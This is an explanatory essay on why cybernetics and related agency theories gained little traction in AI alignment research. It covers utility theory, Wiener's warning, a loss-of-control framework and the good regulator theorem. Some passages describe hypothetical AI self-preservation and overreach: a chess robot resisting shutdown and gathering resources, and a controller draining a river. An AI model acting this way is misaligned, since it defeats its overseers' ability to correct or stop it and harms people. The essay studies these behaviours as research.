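# Why cybernetics, perceptual control theory, active inference and enactivism gained little uptake in alignment research

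## How alignment research pictured an agent, and what counts as uptake

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend, especially systems more capable than people. Most of it relies on some picture of an agent, meaning something that senses its surroundings, has something like goals, and acts. Researchers in other fields had been developing such pictures for decades, and cybernetics, perceptual control theory, active inference and enactivism each offer one. Alignment researchers came across all four, argued about some of them at length, and built little on any of them. They may have overlooked something useful, or the theories may have been of little use to them.

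### Where the discussion took place

Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a community blog and forum about reasoning and AI, in February 2009. A more specialised site, the Agent Foundations Forum, followed around 2015. The Alignment Forum replaced it on 29 October 2018, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) presented the site as a hub for technical research that would also help newcomers get started. By then universities and companies were also working on alignment. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, had opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016,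 and DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams.

The AI Alignment Forum's rules affected how an outside theory could reach its readers. According to the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), about 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Everyone else could post on LessWrong and wait for a member to promote the post, or submit it to a review queue. Readers' ratings took the place of journal peer review.

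A survey of 34 early users gives a rough idea of what they wanted to read. They rated each kind of post from 1 (one a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw). New theory of the kind MIRI or CHAI produced scored 4.4, formal work with a doubtful or peripheral link to alignment scored 3.5, and interesting technical ideas with no link scored 2.2. So there was some interest in unusual material if somebody could show how it connected to alignment. The same FAQ recommended four introductory series to newcomers, by writers from MIRI, the Alignment Research Center and DeepMind. None of the series started from any of the outside traditions.

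### Beliefs, utilities and choice

The picture these researchers shared came from economics and decision theory. An agent has beliefs, which are probabilities. It has goals, which a utility function records by giving every outcome a number. And it picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average utility of the action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

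Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* works through a small example. Suppose an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take one apple and flip a coin, giving the agent an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, and the apple is worth 1, so the agent trades. It would trade whatever the odds, because both prizes are worth more than the apple. If tails gave only one plum, the decision would depend on the probabilities. An agent that thinks the coin is fair would value the gamble at 1.25 and trade, but one that puts the chance of heads at 0.2 would value it at 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 and keep its apple.

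The numbers need not exist inside the agent. Yudkowsky's other example is a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as a fixed budget allows. With minor caveats, his spending will look as if he had put one consistent price on a life, whether or not he ever thinks of a figure. Expected utility theory describes how competent choices look from outside, without specifying the mechanism that produces them. Cybernetics and perceptual control theory are mostly about that mechanism.

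The usual reason to expect an AI to fit this description is a coherence argument, which holds that an agent that does not fit it will sooner or later hurt itself by its own standards. For example, someone might prefer onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. If he pays a penny to swap his mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, he ends up with his original slice and a penny less. Omohundro (2009) applied this argument to AI in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would look for all such weaknesses and remove them where the drawbacks were tolerable, and that the limit of this process is an expected-utility maximiser.

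The mathematics behind this is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that any agent meeting four conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions. The agent can rank any two prospects (completeness), its rankings contain no cycles (transitivity), and they shift continuously as probabilities shift (continuity). Its preference between two prospects also stays the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third (independence).

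The weak point is completeness, the assumption that an agent has no gaps in its preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, note that an agent with such gaps can avoid exploitation by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post by EJT, argues more bluntly that the theorems people kept invoking do not exist in the form they needed. A separate objection is that the description is too easy to satisfy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is coherent under a utility function that ranks that history first.

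Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this, acknowledging that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argued that people couldn't spot the mistakes of a much smarter machine, so it would look coherent to them anyway. That is a reasonable point about how such a machine would appear, but it doesn't show that every capable agent must be a utility maximiser. Even so, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) still describes utility maximisation as the standard account of rational action in machine learning and AI safety.

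### The reinforcement-learning version

Machine learning supplied a second form of the same picture. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding some of its actions so that it learns to get more reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns everything so far into probabilities for the next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total, usually with later rewards shrunk by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

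expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The RL researcher Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximizing expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) worked out when that is true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) summarizes the result: an ordinary reward function can express a set of preferences exactly when those preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth about timing. Completeness is one of the four, so any problem with it is also a problem for the RL picture.

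The step that mattered for alignment was learning the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a user give feedback on an agent's behaviour, that a second model learn from this feedback what the user wants, and that the agent train on that model's scores. This separates what to achieve from how to achieve it. The paper also argues briefly that the separation loses nothing in principle, because if any acceptable behaviour exists, a reward function that rewards only acceptable histories makes that behaviour optimal. The hard part is finding such a function.

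Abel and colleagues also point out that RL has an agreed mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no agreed model of an agent, which is treated as whatever solves the problem. They would like RL to aim for a general science of agents, and they name cybernetics among the fields that have this aim. On their account, then, RL in 2024 still lacked a model of the agent that an outside theory of agency might have supplied.

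### Why the picture suited the worry

Early alignment researchers worried mainly about a very capable system with the wrong goal, a worry that is easy to express in expected utility theory. The theory constrains how an agent pursues its goal but not which goal it has, so a system can become better at choosing actions without its goal improving.

Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by its own utility function, and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to get more computers and energy, because they would let it play more chess. Nobody programmed in either tendency. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) generalised this in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, arguing that more resources help with nearly all goals, so most goals would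 put a superintelligent agent in conflict with people who are using those resources.

Russell (2014) made the argument in engineering terms in *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if a controller maximises a factory's output and each litre of river water adds a little output, the best plan is to take the whole river, because the objective has no term for the river.

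Soares and Fallenstein knew the picture was incomplete. They said that writing down a utility function and computing its expected value does not specify the problem, because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. They treated this gap as a set of mathematical problems to solve within the field. That programme became known as agent foundations, the study of what agents, goals and beliefs are, and it is a useful comparison for the theories that came from outside the field.

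Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 87% used utility maximisation in some form, while 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values. Their sample came from papers citing four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback. Maximising a learned score is part of that method, so the 87% figure describes that line of work better than it does the whole field.

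It is less clear whether the picture fits the language models of 2026. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a utility ranking to each model. The rankings predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and similar pieces for a competition whose winner would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Blind judges preferred the pieces written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Pieces written after a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8% of the time. So a utility function can summarise a model's choices very well without predicting how hard the model will work. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that as frontier models reason and act for longer, their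 failures look more like random variation and less like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Neither result rules out a future system that fits the picture, but both weaken the case for assuming it.

### Four other pictures

**Cybernetics** is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s. It describes a system in terms of a feedback loop instead of beliefs and utility. The system senses some quantity, compares it with a reference value, and acts to shrink the difference. The standard cybernetic example is a thermostat, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, also puts at the simple end of a scale of agency. Interest in cybernetics continues. For example, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) maps six cybernetic laws onto design principles for today's AI agents.

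**Perceptual control theory** (PCT) is William Powers's development of that idea for living things. It holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions at reference values. A driver in a crosswind, for example, keeps adjusting the wheel to hold the view of the lane constant. Instead of a utility function, PCT has a hierarchy of control loops, in which higher loops set the reference values for lower ones.

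**Active inference** is an account of perception and action based on Karl Friston's free energy principle, the claim that anything that persists can be described as minimising a bound on the surprise of what it senses. The agent predicts what it will sense and acts to make those predictions come true, so a preference becomes a kind of prediction. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) presents active inference to AI safety readers through the example of an organism that has to stay within a narrow range of states. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) repeats a common criticism, that people who use active inference mistake a way of describing a system for a fact about what the system does.

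**Enactivism** is the view that cognition is the activity of a living body maintaining itself and making sense of its surroundings. Many enactivists start from autopoiesis, the process by which a living cell continually produces its own parts and boundary. On this view, things matter to an organism because it can die, and it has no separate list of goals that an engineer could copy or replace.

The differences have practical consequences. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat's sensor, the room goes cold. Anyone who understands the control loop can predict this, but a utility function fitted to the thermostat's past behaviour might not, because that behaviour fits a goal for the room's temperature as well as it fits one for the sensor's. A controller that holds factory output at a set level does not need the rest of the river's water once output reaches that level, although a powerful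 enough controller might still take drastic action to keep it there.

### What counts as uptake, and what might explain its absence

Uptake means how far a field uses a theory, and it comes in five steps:

1. Researchers mention the theory.
2. They debate it, with arguments about its content.
3. They borrow a concept from it and use that concept in their own work.
4. They derive a result or a method from it that they could not easily have had otherwise.
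5. Somebody funds a programme of work on it.

A theory can skip steps. A funder may pay for a programme before it has produced any result, and a concept can come into use with hardly any debate. Independent reinvention does not count as uptake, though it suggests that the original idea had some value. Repairing an old theorem and then using it counts as step four.

Five explanations for low uptake are worth testing, and more than one may hold for the same theory.

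| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Notation: the theory's language costs too much to learn | Able readers report that they tried and failed; use grows after a clear translation | A clear translation appears and nobody builds on it |
| Prestige: the theory has the wrong reputation or the wrong friends | Researchers dismiss it before they discuss its content | A famous theory goes unused, or an obscure one gets used |
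| Testability: nobody can check it or make it do anything | Critics ask for a prediction or a working system and get none | The field embraces other theories that are just as hard to test |
| Institutional network: no one inside the field carries it | Use rises and falls with one person or one grant | Well-placed, funded advocates push it and others still ignore it |
| Fit to the problem: it answers a different question | People who understand it well try to apply it and come away with nothing | Someone gets a useful alignment result from it, or the field later rebuilds the same idea |

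Poor fit or poor testability would justify the field in ignoring a theory. The other three reasons would not, although a busy researcher might still sensibly skip a theory that takes a year to learn. The written record also overrepresents fit and testability, because researchers who reject a theory in public usually give one of those reasons, and hardly anyone posts to say that they stopped reading early on or had never met anybody who worked on the theory.

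## Cybernetics: the warning was kept and the theory was left behind

Cybernetics is the oldest of the four theories. Its separation from AI is unusually well documented because one of AI's founders wrote down why he wanted the two fields to be separate. Alignment research began about half a century later, and its researchers kept one of Norbert Wiener's warnings but made little use of the theory behind it.

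### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleague Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to arrive, so the device had to forecast from tracking data where the aircraft would be when the shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to a general idea of purpose. A system behaves purposefully if it acts to reduce the difference between its present state and an intended one. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action opposes the difference.

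Wiener and Bigelow published the idea in 1943 with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, in a short paper called "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". The paper's new claim was that one analysis covers machines, animals and human intentions. Feedback itself was older, since steam engines had used governors in the nineteenth century.

Feedback needs timely information as well as the power to act. Suppose a controller should keep a room at 20°C and the room is at 16°C. If the controller removes half of the remaining error at each step, the error falls from 4 degrees to 2, then 1, then 0.5. If it removes the whole error at once, it finishes in one step. But if it tries to remove the whole error using readings that are one step old, it keeps heating after the room has reached 20°C, and the temperature cycles through 16, 20, 24, 24, 20 and 16 forever. Wiener later applied the same requirement to people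 who supervise machines.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby extended the idea with the homeostat, a machine he built in 1948. It had four units, each with a moving needle, and each unit's output affected the others. As long as the needles stayed near the centre, the wiring stayed the same. When a needle strayed too far, a stepping switch changed that unit's connections at random, and kept doing so until the whole machine settled. Each switch had 25 positions, so there were 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The homeostat could find a stable arrangement that Ashby had not specified, but only by blind search, and every extra unit would have multiplied the combinations by 25.

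Ashby wrote that the subject of cybernetics was "all possible machines", whether or not anyone had made them. David Auerbach quotes the passage in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, his 2017 review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ronald Kline's history of cybernetics.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's best-known general result, the law of requisite variety, concerns how much a regulator can do with a limited set of responses. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities. The law, from his *Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), puts a lower limit on the variety of outcomes, given the variety of the disturbances and of the regulator's responses.

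Suppose the sun warms a greenhouse by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, each equally likely. The regulator has one vent, which cools the greenhouse by 4 degrees when open and does nothing when shut.

| Warming by the sun | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result with the vent shut | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Result with the vent open | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
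| A good choice | shut | shut | shut | shut | open | open | open | open |
| Result of that choice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The regulator has cut eight possible outcomes to four, and no other way of using the vent would cut them further. With the vent in either position, each outcome comes from only one level of warming. Across both positions, an outcome can therefore come from at most two levels, so eight levels must produce at least four outcomes. In bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities, the disturbances amount to 3 and the responses to 1, so at least 3 − 1 = 2 remain in the outcome. To hold the greenhouse at one temperature, the regulator would need eight vent settings.

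The proof assumes that a single response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, but this is false for many real systems. If the greenhouse had thick walls that cancelled the first 2 degrees of warming, several kinds of weather would lead to the same outcome even without a regulator.

Ashby's law is mathematically sound, but by itself it doesn't show that simple safeguards must fail against complicated machines. A reviewer who can only approve or reject an AI system's proposals has two responses to the many things the system might propose. Rejection leads to the same outcome, no action, whatever the proposal was, and the law assumes that no response works this way. The law's limit does apply if the reviewer wants many different jobs done well, each needing a different correction, because rejecting everything would then achieve nothing.

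### How AI separated from cybernetics

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, proposed a summer project on what he called "artificial intelligence". In a hostile review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book edited by Brian Bloomfield, he later wrote that he had chosen the name partly to escape association with cybernetics. Its "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided" to him, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. A draft of McCarthy's *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence* has a file date of 1989, more than thirty years after the proposal.

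He told the story differently in an interview published as Nilsson's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), where he said of the workshop that he "had to call it something". He also recalled hoping that the papers he and Claude Shannon collected for the volume *Automata Studies* would be more about intelligence and less about automata. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the interview would not guess that Wiener had anything to do with the name.

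McCarthy had a real technical disagreement with the cyberneticists. In the review he wrote that the Dartmouth meeting was the first to publicly emphasize that AI was about programming computers rather than building special machines. He said that Wiener, Ashby, John von Neumann and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had not thought of it that way. He granted that Alan Turing had made the point in 1950, and that neither his own early work nor Marvin Minsky's had assumed programmable computers. The homeostat illustrates his objection, since Ashby had to build a physical device to test one idea about adaptation.

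Even so, AI owed more to cybernetics than McCarthy's remark suggests. Cordeschi points out in *AI Turns Fifty* (2007) that a computer can imitate an analogue feedback device with conditional branching, the instruction that makes a program's next step depend on an earlier result. Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, dismissed the homeostat at a 1955 symposium and told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced him. But Cordeschi notes that in 1968 Minsky credited cybernetics with giving people a technical basis for describing machines in mental terms. AI researchers kept talking about machines that choose and have goals after they had dropped the feedback loops that first justified such talk.

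Personal friction ran in both directions. Kline found a 1954 letter in which Wiener bluntly dismissed economic work by Herbert Simon, who was soon to be one of AI's founders, and Auerbach concludes that cyberneticians ignored Simon, not the reverse. But such friction can't explain a separation that outlasted the people involved. *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* (Mirowski, 2003) quotes Simon describing a similar break between AI and operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. The two fields went separate ways after about 1960, and new generations in each hardly knew the other's techniques, even though nobody had named AI to get away from operations research.

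Funding explains little about the choice of the name "artificial intelligence", though it explains more about what happened afterwards. The Rockefeller Foundation had supported Wiener and Rosenblueth in the 1940s and also paid for the Dartmouth workshop, so a link with cybernetics would not obviously have hurt an applicant there. The foundation's support for Dartmouth was cautious, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. McCarthy asked for $13,500 for two months, and the foundation's officer offered $7,500 for five weeks, calling it "a modest gamble".

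Larger sums came after ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a computing programme in the early 1960s under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who counted AI as relevant. In his review, McCarthy calls this good fortune because AI's founders did not have to win over physicists and biologists on advisory committees. Wiener refused military funding, but cybernetics still had supporters in government. Auerbach reports that the CIA created the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, and another review of Kline's book, *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, mentions a Cybernetics Technology Office at ARPA.

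In Auerbach's summary, Kline attributes the decline of cybernetics to the deaths of its leading figures and younger researchers' lack of sympathy for it, not to any deliberate effort to end it. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that AI began as a brand that helped researchers at a few elite universities win support, and that in the 1960s its leaders drew firm boundaries that left out parts of cybernetics. Allen Newell, Simon's collaborator, recalled that people who worked on continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments and AI people in computer science. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were among the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and between them they founded the three leading American centres for AI.

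On this evidence, McCarthy's dislike of Wiener probably influenced the name "artificial intelligence" but little else. AI and cybernetics separated because of a disagreement about method, and departments, awards and graduate training kept them apart. By the time alignment research began, a newcomer could learn AI thoroughly without reading Ashby.

Although cybernetics lost, it left AI a major method for building learning machines, neural networks, but Wiener's account of purpose was not carried over with them. Neural networks go back to a 1943 model of the neuron by McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and research on them belonged to cybernetics before AI had a name. Auerbach overstates this legacy when he describes the success of deep learning, with Go as an example, as a victory for Wiener's picture of minds as embodied creatures in an environment. The programs that mastered Go had no body and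 hardly any environment beyond the board.

### Wiener's 1960 warning

Alignment researchers know Wiener mainly for *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which argues against the belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program that gave numerical weights to features of the board, such as mobility and pieces gained, and adjusted those weights by comparing games it had won with games it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener argued that people could in principle work out how such a machine reached its decisions, but perhaps only long after it had acted.

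Wiener then asked what happens if the machine's goal is slightly wrong. A machine trained on war games might win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country it was meant to defend, if the rules for scoring differed from what the country wanted. He compared this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In the sentence that people now quote, he wrote that if we can't interfere effectively with a machine once it has started, we need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is one we truly want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

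Stuart Russell quotes this sentence in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and it is now commonly cited as an early statement of the alignment problem. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* matches passages from the essay with Yudkowsky's writing on badly specified wishes and with a debate about whether people would build AI as a tool or as an agent.

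The sentence is a conditional, however, and its first half comes from cybernetics. Wiener held that human action is itself a feedback process, so the power to stop a machine is no use without information about when to stop it. He compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who can't stand up because he no longer senses his body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory set to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped. The owner had both the wrong objective and slow feedback. Russell's example of the factory that drains a river includes only the wrong objective.

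Wiener thought that any two controllers acting together on very different time scales would have trouble, whichever was faster. The room that swings between 16 and 24 degrees is a small example, because its controller is strong enough and aims at the right temperature but always acts on outdated information. The LessWrong post leaves this part out, ending its extract about oversight one sentence before Wiener says that human action is a feedback action.

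Wiener was also sceptical of the mathematics that alignment researchers later adopted. He said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games fitted noughts and crosses but did not describe how real game-playing machines worked, and he doubted that it was realistic for war or business. In his example, Admiral Nelson won by judging how inexperienced his opponents were, and would have lost that advantage by preparing for perfect ones. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved the theorem behind the expected-utility picture, so the field restated Wiener's warning in a tradition he distrusted. That was reasonable, since a utility function expresses "the wrong purpose" more exactly than anything in his essay, but it leaves out the supervisor's delay.

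Alignment researchers did come back to supervision, which is a problem about feedback loops, but they reached it through machine learning and didn't need Wiener. Leike and colleagues' reward modelling makes a person's feedback part of training, and oversight researchers study how people can judge work that is too difficult or too fast for them to check.

### Whether anything was lost

Perhaps the field missed nothing, because the useful parts of cybernetics had already passed into other subjects. Wiener came close to this view in the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, where he worried that ideas from the first edition had become so familiar to engineers that the book might seem "trite and commonplace".

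The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the case more sharply in a 1996 notebook entry, also called *Cybernetics*, which described the field as a science that had dissolved into the others. He argued that the study of machines in general becomes dynamics or the theory of computation, and that the study of communication and control is limited because animals, machines and societies work quite differently in detail. They share only very general truths, such as the need for an information channel, and he thought these were already common knowledge wherever they were useful. He placed the burden of proof on anyone who expected more from the field.

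Much of the history supports him. Control engineers developed the mathematics of feedback far beyond Wiener's book. Shannon's information theory came out of the same circle, and Auerbach thinks it lasted better because it was a definite set of equations, while Wiener's larger vision "has resisted precise scientific formulation". RL also relies on equations that Richard Bellman developed for optimal control in the 1950s.

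RL dropped the reference value, the level at which a controller such as a thermostat stops acting. An RL agent tries to increase its total reward instead. A designer can restore the level by giving the highest reward when some quantity is at its target, and control engineers do this routinely, so the newer mathematics can express everything the older could. Only the default changed, from holding a quantity steady to getting as much of it as possible, but that may matter to people worried about machines that take too much.

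In August 2021 Shalizi revisited his entry and called it "a little harsh". He still did not think that cybernetics held a neglected body of theory, but he now thought he had been "overly optimistic" in assuming that people everywhere had absorbed ideas like the need for a working feedback channel. His revised view fits the alignment case. Nobody has pointed to a theorem in Wiener that would have solved an alignment problem. It is more plausible that cybernetics would have led researchers to ask some questions earlier, such as what the supervisor can sense, how late the signal arrives, and which corrections are still possible by then.

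### The return of cybernetics in 2026

Those questions are central to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that even long discussions of humanity losing control to AI seldom define control, and it names Russell's *Human Compatible* among the works that lack a definition. Cybernetics had offered one in the 1940s, so the omission is evidence that this literature had drawn little on cybernetics.

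Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list four requirements for it. A person or group must be able to set and change goals. It must have a working control loop that senses, decides and intervenes. It must have requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of its parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. Control can fail at any of these points. Sensing fails, for instance, when indicators lag behind events, as they did for Wiener's factory owner.

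Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone can stop them from getting what they want. This can happen even with systems far below human ability. The paper therefore treats loss of control as something that has long existed. This makes the concept easier to apply to present systems, but it also puts an ordinary supply failure in the same category as a machine takeover, which people who worry mainly about takeover may find unhelpful.

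The paper uses Ashby fairly loosely, applying "requisite variety" to a system's physical power, how often it can intervene, and whether it uses the strength it has. None of these uses depends on his inequality about outcomes, and a reader could replace the term with "enough capacity" and lose little. So when Chin and colleagues define control, they borrow concepts from cybernetics, which is the third step on the scale of uptake, and go no further.

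*It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, repeats the account in which the movement faded while economics, computer science, ecology and management absorbed its vocabulary. The essay dates Wiener's proposal to 1951, three years after his book came out. It and *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, the 2026 paper that maps cybernetic laws onto the design of AI agents, show that the name "cybernetics" has become respectable again, at least among people who write about policy and engineering.

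The two literatures cite each other unevenly. Chin and colleagues cite a good deal of alignment research, including a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues on how people might gradually lose influence as AI takes over economic and cultural roles. Their own paper is too new to judge by how often it has been cited. Alignment researchers usually cite Wiener for the sentence about purpose, and they seldom cite anything he or Ashby proved. The main exception is the good regulator theorem, which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970.

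## The good regulator theorem: a cybernetic result that alignment researchers rebuilt

Engineers who design a regulator, such as a control system for airport traffic, often start by modeling the system they want to regulate. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, tried to prove that a model is necessary. They also wanted to apply the result to the brain. If regulation requires a model, then a brain that keeps an animal alive must model its surroundings, and neurologists would know to look for those models.

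Alignment researchers would like a similar proof about AI. If competent behaviour requires a model of the world, then every sufficiently capable system has one, and people might be able to extract it and check the system's plans against it. This gave some researchers a reason to revisit a cybernetics paper half a century old.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Their proof uses three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. R is the regulator's response. Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. The rule is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1.

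Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = − sum over outcomes of p(z) × log₂ p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is 0 bits if one outcome is certain and 1 bit if there are only two outcomes and they are equally likely. The best regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as small as possible.

Suppose a greenhouse gets cold, cloudy and sunny days equally often. Its regulator can run a heater, do nothing or open a vent. On a cloudy day the air outside is as warm as the air inside, so opening the vent makes no difference. The table gives the resulting temperature in degrees.

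| Response | Cold day | Cloudy day | Sunny day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Open the vent | 10 | 20 | 20 |

A regulator might bring the greenhouse to 20 degrees on cold days and cloudy days, but toss a coin on sunny days to decide whether to open the vent or do nothing. The greenhouse is then at 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 25 with probability 1/6, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. The entropy falls to 0 if the regulator always opens the vent on sunny days and rises to 0.92 bits if it never opens it.

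The same reasoning works for any table. Suppose that in some state a regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome z₁ and sometimes to z₂, and that z₁ is at least as likely as z₂ overall. Shifting some probability from the response that gives z₂ to the one that gives z₁ makes the two outcomes more unequal in probability. This lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore mix its responses to a given state only if they all produce the same outcome.

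Such harmless mixing is possible on cloudy days, when doing nothing and opening the vent both give 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby called this unnecessary complexity. Removing it leaves one response for each state: run the heater when it is cold, do nothing when it is cloudy, and open the vent when it is sunny. The whole theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a function of S.

### Why this falls short of a model

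A function of S can be a constant. For example, if a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its door is shut, the best regulator keeps the door shut every day. This response is a constant function of the weather, so by the theorem's standard the regulator is a model of the weather.

According to the paper's abstract, the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which normally means that the two match part for part, but the proof allows any number of states to share one response. Commenting on the proof, Conant and Ashby also conceded that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex, so the "every" in their title was wrong by their own account. They also noticed how flexible the word "model" was. After listing several definitions of similarity between machines, they remarked that it might seem "one could make practically any assertion one likes"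 and then adjust the definitions until it was true.

Low entropy is also an odd measure of good regulation, since a greenhouse that is always too hot, at exactly 45 degrees, has an entropy of zero. And the theorem has surprisingly little to do with feedback, the central idea of cybernetics. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because something has to go wrong before the regulator can respond. They illustrated the alternative, anticipation, with a cow in a stream of icy air. Nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its body starts producing heat before its blood has cooled. The paper concentrates on regulators that anticipate, though Conant and Ashby thought that much of the argument also applied to those that respond to error, such as thermostats.

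Few readers seem to have got far enough to notice these problems. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on the notation in 2016 and derived his own version on his blog. One reader replied with *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), a post that tries to reconstruct the meaning of the paper's formula for regulation. Someone else asked on StackExchange for a rigorous proof of the theorem, which they had seen compared in importance to Einstein's results. According to a comment under a later LessWrong post about the theorem, nobody had answered, although the paper had 1,317 citations by then.

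The paper's title remains better known than its proof. The Santa Fe Institute reprinted the paper in its anthology *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. Crutchfield's introduction to it, *Requisite Complexity*, places it in a tradition that complex-systems research has revived. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues against machine consciousness but accepts that every good regulator must contain a model. However, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* reports that a graduate student at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby had worked, asked an engineering teacher there about a closely related result from control theory. The teacher hadn't heard of it and called it trivial after the student explained it.

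### Wentworth's repair

In February 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He said Conant and Ashby's original paper had "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a maths paper. He objected to its weak notion of a model and to an unannounced switch in the argument. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that gets information about disturbances, but their proof gives it perfect knowledge of the system state S, so it doesn't need to reconstruct S.

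Wentworth first gave the regulator an observation X in place of S, and replaced minimum entropy with maximum expected utility as the goal. The best response then depends only on the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the states of S given X. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds identically to observations that lead to the same posterior, as if it had computed the posterior and then discarded the observation. This result covers imperfect knowledge, but it describes only the regulator's behaviour, which a lookup table containing no posterior could reproduce.

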